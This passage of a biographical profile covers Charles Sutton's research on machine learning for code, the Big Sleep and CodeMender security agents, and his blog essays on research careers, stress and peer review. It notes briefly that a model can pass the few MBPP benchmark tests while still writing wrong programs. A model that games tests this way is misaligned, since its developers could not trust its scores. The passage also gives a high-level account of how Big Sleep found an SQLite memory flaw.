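Existing tools find a program's invariants by running it several times and noting what was true in every run. In *Can Large Language Models Reason about Program Invariants?*, Pei, Bieber and colleagues (2023) trained language models to predict invariants from the code alone. The best version used a scratchpad and worked through the program in order. Its invariants were about as good as those from a conventional tool that had records of five runs.

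With only five runs, a conventional tool might wrongly conclude that the list is never empty because it happened to contain something each time. The result is still useful because the model doesn't need to run the program, and some code is hard to run or has no suitable test inputs.

Two other papers are about tools for data analysts, which he had also worked on at the Turing Institute. One, from 2023, is about generating code in the interactive notebooks that data scientists use. The other, *UQE* (2024), presents a database system for material such as images, conversations and reviews. Users write queries in a version of SQL, the standard database language, but can state the conditions in ordinary English. A language model then identifies the items that meet them.

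Sutton also co-authored, with dozens of others, the 2022 paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters that Google trained on 6,144 of its own chips. PaLM beat the average human score on BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, and could write code. Sutton's Google profile lists the paper but doesn't describe his part in it.

All of these scores are now out of date. A coding agent is a language model that works on software over many steps, using tools such as a code runner. In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (2026), agents built on models such as Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra read files, wrote robot-control programs, ran commands and saved successive versions of their work. *SpecFirst* (2026) sets agents a much larger task than writing a five-line function. They must rebuild a whole command-line program from its documentation and a copy that they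 can run but not read.

Agents also have less need to predict what a program will do, because they can run it. But they still seem to keep track of the program internally. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), researchers used simple classifiers to read properties of the current program from an agent's internal activity. They could also detect properties of versions the agent had not yet written. This shows that the agent's internal activity contains this information, but not necessarily that the agent uses it.

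### Big Sleep and CodeMender

In late 2024, Sutton wrote on Bluesky that "our team" had reached a major milestone when an AI agent discovered its first real-world security vulnerability. The agent was Big Sleep, a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown security flaws. Google Project Zero (2024) published the details under the byline "the Big Sleep team", with an alphabetical list of 16 contributors that includes Sutton and his former student Allamanis. The list doesn't give individual roles.

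The flaw was in SQLite, a widely used database program. SQLite used the number −1 as a special marker in a field that normally held a column number. One function didn't handle this marker correctly and could write to the wrong part of memory, which an attacker could probably have exploited. The developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before it reached an official release.

The team gave the agent a recent change to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that might remain. Its first test failed because it needed an extension that wasn't installed. The agent then searched the code for a built-in feature it could use instead and wrote a new test, which crashed the program. The bug it found was only loosely related to the original change, which often happens to human researchers too.

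The team also tried fuzzing, the standard method of feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs, and failed to find the bug in 150 hours of processor time. But the fuzzer they used is poorly suited to database queries, and they thought one designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

According to the online timeline *Big Sleep (Google Project Zero + DeepMind)*, Google announced in July 2025 that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, which only attackers had known about. McDade (2025), in *Google DeepMind Unveils AI Agent That Finds and Fixes Code Vulnerabilities*, describes this as the first time an AI agent prevented a cyberattack. By August 2025 the project had reported about 20 vulnerabilities. In 2026 Heather Adkins, a Google vice president for security, mentioned Big Sleep in the announcement of Glasswing, a software security initiative led by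 Anthropic.

Sutton is one of 13 people credited in *Introducing CodeMender* (2025), by Popa and Flynn, which presents an agent that repairs security flaws in software. In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. In one case, a crash report pointed to a memory overflow, but the agent traced the cause to a different part of the program, which handled nested elements of a document incorrectly.

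CodeMender combines a language model with debuggers, fuzzing and tools that reason about code mathematically. A second model compares the old and new versions of the code to look for unwanted changes. This design matches the advice in Sutton's 2017 survey to combine statistical models with strict checks. In October 2025, human researchers still reviewed every patch before submitting it. Popa and Flynn don't report how many patches the reviewers rejected, so we can't tell from the 72 fixes how often the system is right, though they are evidence that it is useful.

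Google now sells CodeMender to businesses as part of its cloud services, according to Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed*.

### Collaborators and current role

Sutton has worked with several of the same people throughout his time at Google:

- **Augustus Odena**: property signatures, BUSTLE, the 2021 program synthesis paper and scratchpads.
- **David Bieber**: BUSTLE, scratchpads and invariants, as well as a 2020 paper on neural networks that learn to execute programs.
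- **Kensen Shi**: BUSTLE, invariants and data science notebooks.
- **Pengcheng Yin**: PaLM, invariants, notebooks and UQE.
- **Hanjun Dai**: BUSTLE, CrossBeam and UQE.
- **Henryk Michalewski**: both 2021 papers on language models and code, PaLM, notebooks and Big Sleep.
- **Petros Maniatis and Koushik Sen**: Big Sleep and CodeMender.

The publication list on his Google profile ends with UQE in 2024, but the CodeMender credits show he was still working on code security in October 2025. On Bluesky he describes his field as "Deep learning to help people write code" and gives his job as Research Scientist at Google DeepMind, the same title he had when he moved to Google Brain in 2018.

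## What has he said in public about research and AI?

Outside his papers, Sutton has written much more about how to do research than about AI. He has kept a blog since at least 2013, first on Blogger and later on his own site, under the name The Exclusive. On his Google profile, he describes it as advice for researchers, reflections on academia and expatriate life, and "sillier matters". He was still adding to it in July 2025, when he used Bluesky to announce a post called *What my PhD in computer science taught me about gardening*.

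### Choosing what to work on

Allamanis credited Sutton with teaching him a taste for research problems. In *Taste in research, and the paradox of deciding what not to work on* (2014), Sutton writes that much of this taste is knowing what not to work on. A researcher might avoid a method because people say it is fiddly, or a popular topic because its goals look unreachable. He also says he suspects that a few entire fields of computer science are currently pointless, even though they have plenty of funding and prizes.

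He declines to name these fields. He admits that this is probably partly to protect his career, but the main reason he gives is that he doesn't know how people in them have answered his objections. He has never studied the fields carefully because they look uninteresting to him.

The paradox in the title is that the only way to be sure a field isn't worth studying is to study it, which is already part of doing research. Nobody has time to do that for every field that looks doubtful. Sutton's answer is to ignore such fields until they die out or have a success big enough to force a second look. He concludes that a decision not to work on something is always ill-informed.

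"Always" is too strong, because researchers also drop things they know well. Sutton had worked on piecewise training for years before he advised against using it on linear chains. The argument works better for fields a researcher has never entered. Even there, anyone who follows the rule and waits for a major success will arrive after other people have achieved it.

Sutton keeps a list of ideas he wants to pursue. In *Ubiquitous capture and the ideas file* (2013), he says he writes down each project idea as soon as he has it, even if he has to stop in the street or pause a meeting. He labels the ones that would suit an undergraduate, master's or PhD student, and looks through the list when a student asks for a project, usually many months later. He finds every idea exciting at first, so he keeps the ones that still excite him after a week. He has a similar test for grant proposals. If the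 writer doesn't feel like cheering at the end of the introduction, he says, the reviewers probably won't believe it either.

Sutton is suspicious of the ideas that other researchers give away. Computer science papers often end with a list of directions for future work, and in *Future Work* (2013) he calls this custom "immensely strange". He argues that an author should want to keep a good idea and seems to have no reason to publish a bad one.

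He thinks the lists have other purposes, such as marking where the paper stops. A paper about naming variables in Java, for instance, might mention Python to show that its authors have thought of the obvious next step. Sutton tells readers to stay far away from ideas like this, because if they were interesting, the authors would have written about them instead. Authors may also want to claim a promising follow-up early, or to persuade people to use a new tool or proof technique by suggesting what they could do with it. He thinks beginning students may be safest ignoring these sections altogether.

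The puzzle depends on the assumption that authors lose something when other people take up their ideas. Sutton partly rejects this in the same post. He says that whoever does the follow-up will cite the original paper prominently, and that the point of doing the work was for other people to use it. So an author with more good ideas than time has a good reason to publish some of them, and a student who skips every list will miss a few good projects.

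### The Tournament and the Axe

In 2018 Sutton began a series of at least four posts on stress. He opens the first, *Stress in Research. Part I*, by calling research, from one point of view, the best job in the world. He suspects that nobody can do top-quality work without accepting some stress, so he aims to reduce it a little.

The first source of stress is what he calls the Tournament, a series of international competitions that get harder at each stage. Most people who go on to a PhD don't get into their first-choice university, and Sutton says he didn't either. Many don't finish, and many who do finish never get another research job. Even among successful professors, few achieve a groundbreaking result. Papers, jobs and prizes are public, so researchers can see who is ahead of them and suspect that their friends can see it too.

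The second source is the Axe, which falls at the many stages where a researcher either wins a place at the next level or has to leave research. Sutton loved being a postdoc and looked forward to work every day, but he knew that he might have to stop doing research if he didn't make enough progress in two years.

He also warns newcomers that they will meet many people smarter than they are. Even someone who is one in a million, he writes, has 7,600 smarter people in the world. This is slightly overstated, because 7,600 is the size of the whole one-in-a-million group in a population of 7.6 billion, and a typical member would have about half that many people above them. That is still thousands of people, and conferences exist partly to bring them together.

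He advises researchers to keep their self-worth separate from their results, since success depends partly on how well someone plays the game. He dislikes even the reassurance that there is "no shame" in leaving research, because it still treats leaving as a defeat. In his view, leaving is better than succeeding in research for someone who would enjoy another career more or contribute more in it. He also suggests seeing more accomplished colleagues as people to learn from, and not spending too much time staring at the Axe.

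He is less convincing when he explains how such a competitive community can also be so helpful. He argues that competition is a kind of collaboration, because researchers have together set up a contest for attention in the hope that it will bring out the best in everyone. That may be true for those who stay, but the Axe also removes people who would have gone on learning and contributing, and who had little say in the rules. Sutton is drawing on his own experience as someone who had won a permanent post.

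### Why freedom is stressful

Academics have no boss who tells them which task to do first. In *Stress in Research. Part III* (2018), Sutton argues that this freedom is itself stressful. Students want supervision, other universities want examiners for their theses, and funders want reviews of multi-million-pound proposals. None of them know about the others' requests. His own list of requests covers only what he could remember from the past week, and he was on sabbatical at the time. (The sabbatical may also explain the gap between his start at Google and the announcement of his move.)

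Sutton writes that saying no often is essential but still leaves too much to do. Academics are responsible for choosing their own tasks, unlike an employee who may be annoyed when a boss picks the wrong one but isn't to blame. They feel guilty about their choices, partly because each task they don't choose came from someone who asked politely for help. Sometimes he is sure that he is doing the most important thing he has the energy for, rather than the most important thing.

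He gives two reasons why universities shouldn't solve this by managing researchers more closely. First, intellectual freedom includes deciding what to think about. Second, most of the value of good research goes to society, not the employer, so a head of department can't judge which task is worth most. He finds the idea of asking his own head of department "laughable".

The first reason doesn't apply to most of the work he lists. A department could limit how many theses its staff examine, or how many proposals they review, without telling anyone what to think about. The second reason is stronger, but it applies more to universities than to company laboratories, where the employer expects to keep more of the value.

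Sutton had tried a smaller remedy three years earlier, which was to start the day by reading a research paper. In *Early to rise, early to read research papers* (2015), he explains that after writing 50 emails it is easy to forget that he took the job to learn, help people and be creative. He had been doing this for two days, because of jet lag, when he recommended it. In March 2019 he discussed the whole subject on a podcast from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in the episode *Stress in Research, with Charles Sutton* (2019).

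### Conferences and peer review

Sutton has watched machine learning conferences grow. In *Business Cards and Me* (2014), he recalls going to his first one, NIPS, eleven years earlier, when hundreds of people attended. He had printed business cards, but gave away one and received none. By 2018 the conference had been renamed NeurIPS and tickets were scarce. In the *Call for Papers* (2018) for a workshop there, the organisers warned that they would allocate their reserved tickets by review score if they accepted too many papers.

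In a post tagged “advice” on The Exclusive, Sutton says he liked conferences a lot better when the field was smaller. He seems to have written it during the pandemic, since he says it is hard to remember what conferences were like in person. He says it used to be easier to meet new people and to talk about new ideas in small groups of people who were excited by them. But he doesn't romanticise the past, and says that every research community has always had "a callous system" at its core.

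He had already suggested that newcomers at a conference get to know people by making friends with one student from a group that attends the same university. Such students tend to stay together at meals and coffee breaks, which he considers a poor strategy for them but useful for everyone else, because a newcomer who knows one of them can go to lunch with the whole group.

He has also written about how to make research talks easier to follow. A listener who stops to think about one point may miss the next and can't ask the speaker to go back. For a talk in 2016 he therefore put the slides, code, links to papers and a short summary on a web page, which he describes in *On creating a "companion web site" for talks* (2016). He took the idea from Edward Tufte, a critic of PowerPoint who recommends written handouts instead of slides. Sutton agrees that bullet points are too simple for most arguments,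 but thinks Tufte values dense information too highly, because few people can read a dense research paper and listen to its author at the same time. He leaves open the question of why a talk needs slides at all if the handout works.

At the 2018 workshop, on bad habits in machine learning research, Sutton gave an invited talk called "Reviewing models, prepublication models, and other things that tend to make people upset" and sat on a panel about the research process. The organisers cited his blog post *Making unblinding manageable*, in which he looks for a way to reconcile two common practices that conflict. Many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, to stop a famous name or university from influencing the decision. But researchers like to post their papers online under their names before review, so a reviewer can easily find out who wrote them.

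He views criticism favourably. In *Viva la voce* (2015), written when his first PhD student graduated, he describes the British PhD oral examination, in which two examiners typically question the student for two or three hours. Students are usually nervous, but he considers it a privilege for them to have someone read their work so closely. He says most research is ignored, "so any criticism is a compliment".

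### AI as a tool for programmers

Sutton's public remarks about AI itself are much shorter. On his Google profile, he says he is especially excited about using deep learning to search huge collections of code for patterns that show what makes code good. The aim is to build tools that help people write better software.

This aim is difficult because patterns in existing code show what programmers usually do, which isn't always good. Sutton had run into this problem in his own research. His 2013 collection of Java projects was only roughly filtered for quality, and Naturalize used each project's existing habits as its standard, without judging whether they were good. This makes sense for names, where consistency matters most, but it wouldn't help with a security flaw that many programmers repeat.

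In one of his few other comments, Sutton announced Big Sleep's first discovery in late 2024 and presented the work as a way to use AI "to make software more secure". His announcement is only a few sentences long, and he doesn't discuss whether attackers could use similar agents to find flaws first.

Around the same time, Sutton recommended another researcher's guide to designing benchmarks for language models, saying that benchmarks drive decision-making in large modelling projects. MBPP, a Python benchmark he had helped create, shows why their design matters. A program can pass all three of a problem's tests and still be wrong on other inputs. A team that chose between models by this score alone could pick one that is better at passing the tests but no better at programming.

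Sutton takes no position on AI safety or regulation on his Edinburgh homepage or his Google profile. The PaLM paper discusses risks, but it is the joint work of all its authors. According to the abstract, which Sutton includes on his profile, the paper analyses bias and toxic language in the model's output, and studies how much of its training data the model memorised and how this changed with the model's size. A model that repeats its training text could reveal private information or reproduce copyrighted work. The paper also covers wider ethical questions and possible ways to reduce the harms.

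Chowdhery and colleagues also report that performance on many of the BIG-bench tasks rose steeply rather than gradually when they moved to their largest model. They present this as a benefit of scale, but it also makes safety testing harder, because developers can't rely on tests of a smaller model to predict what a larger one will be able to do.
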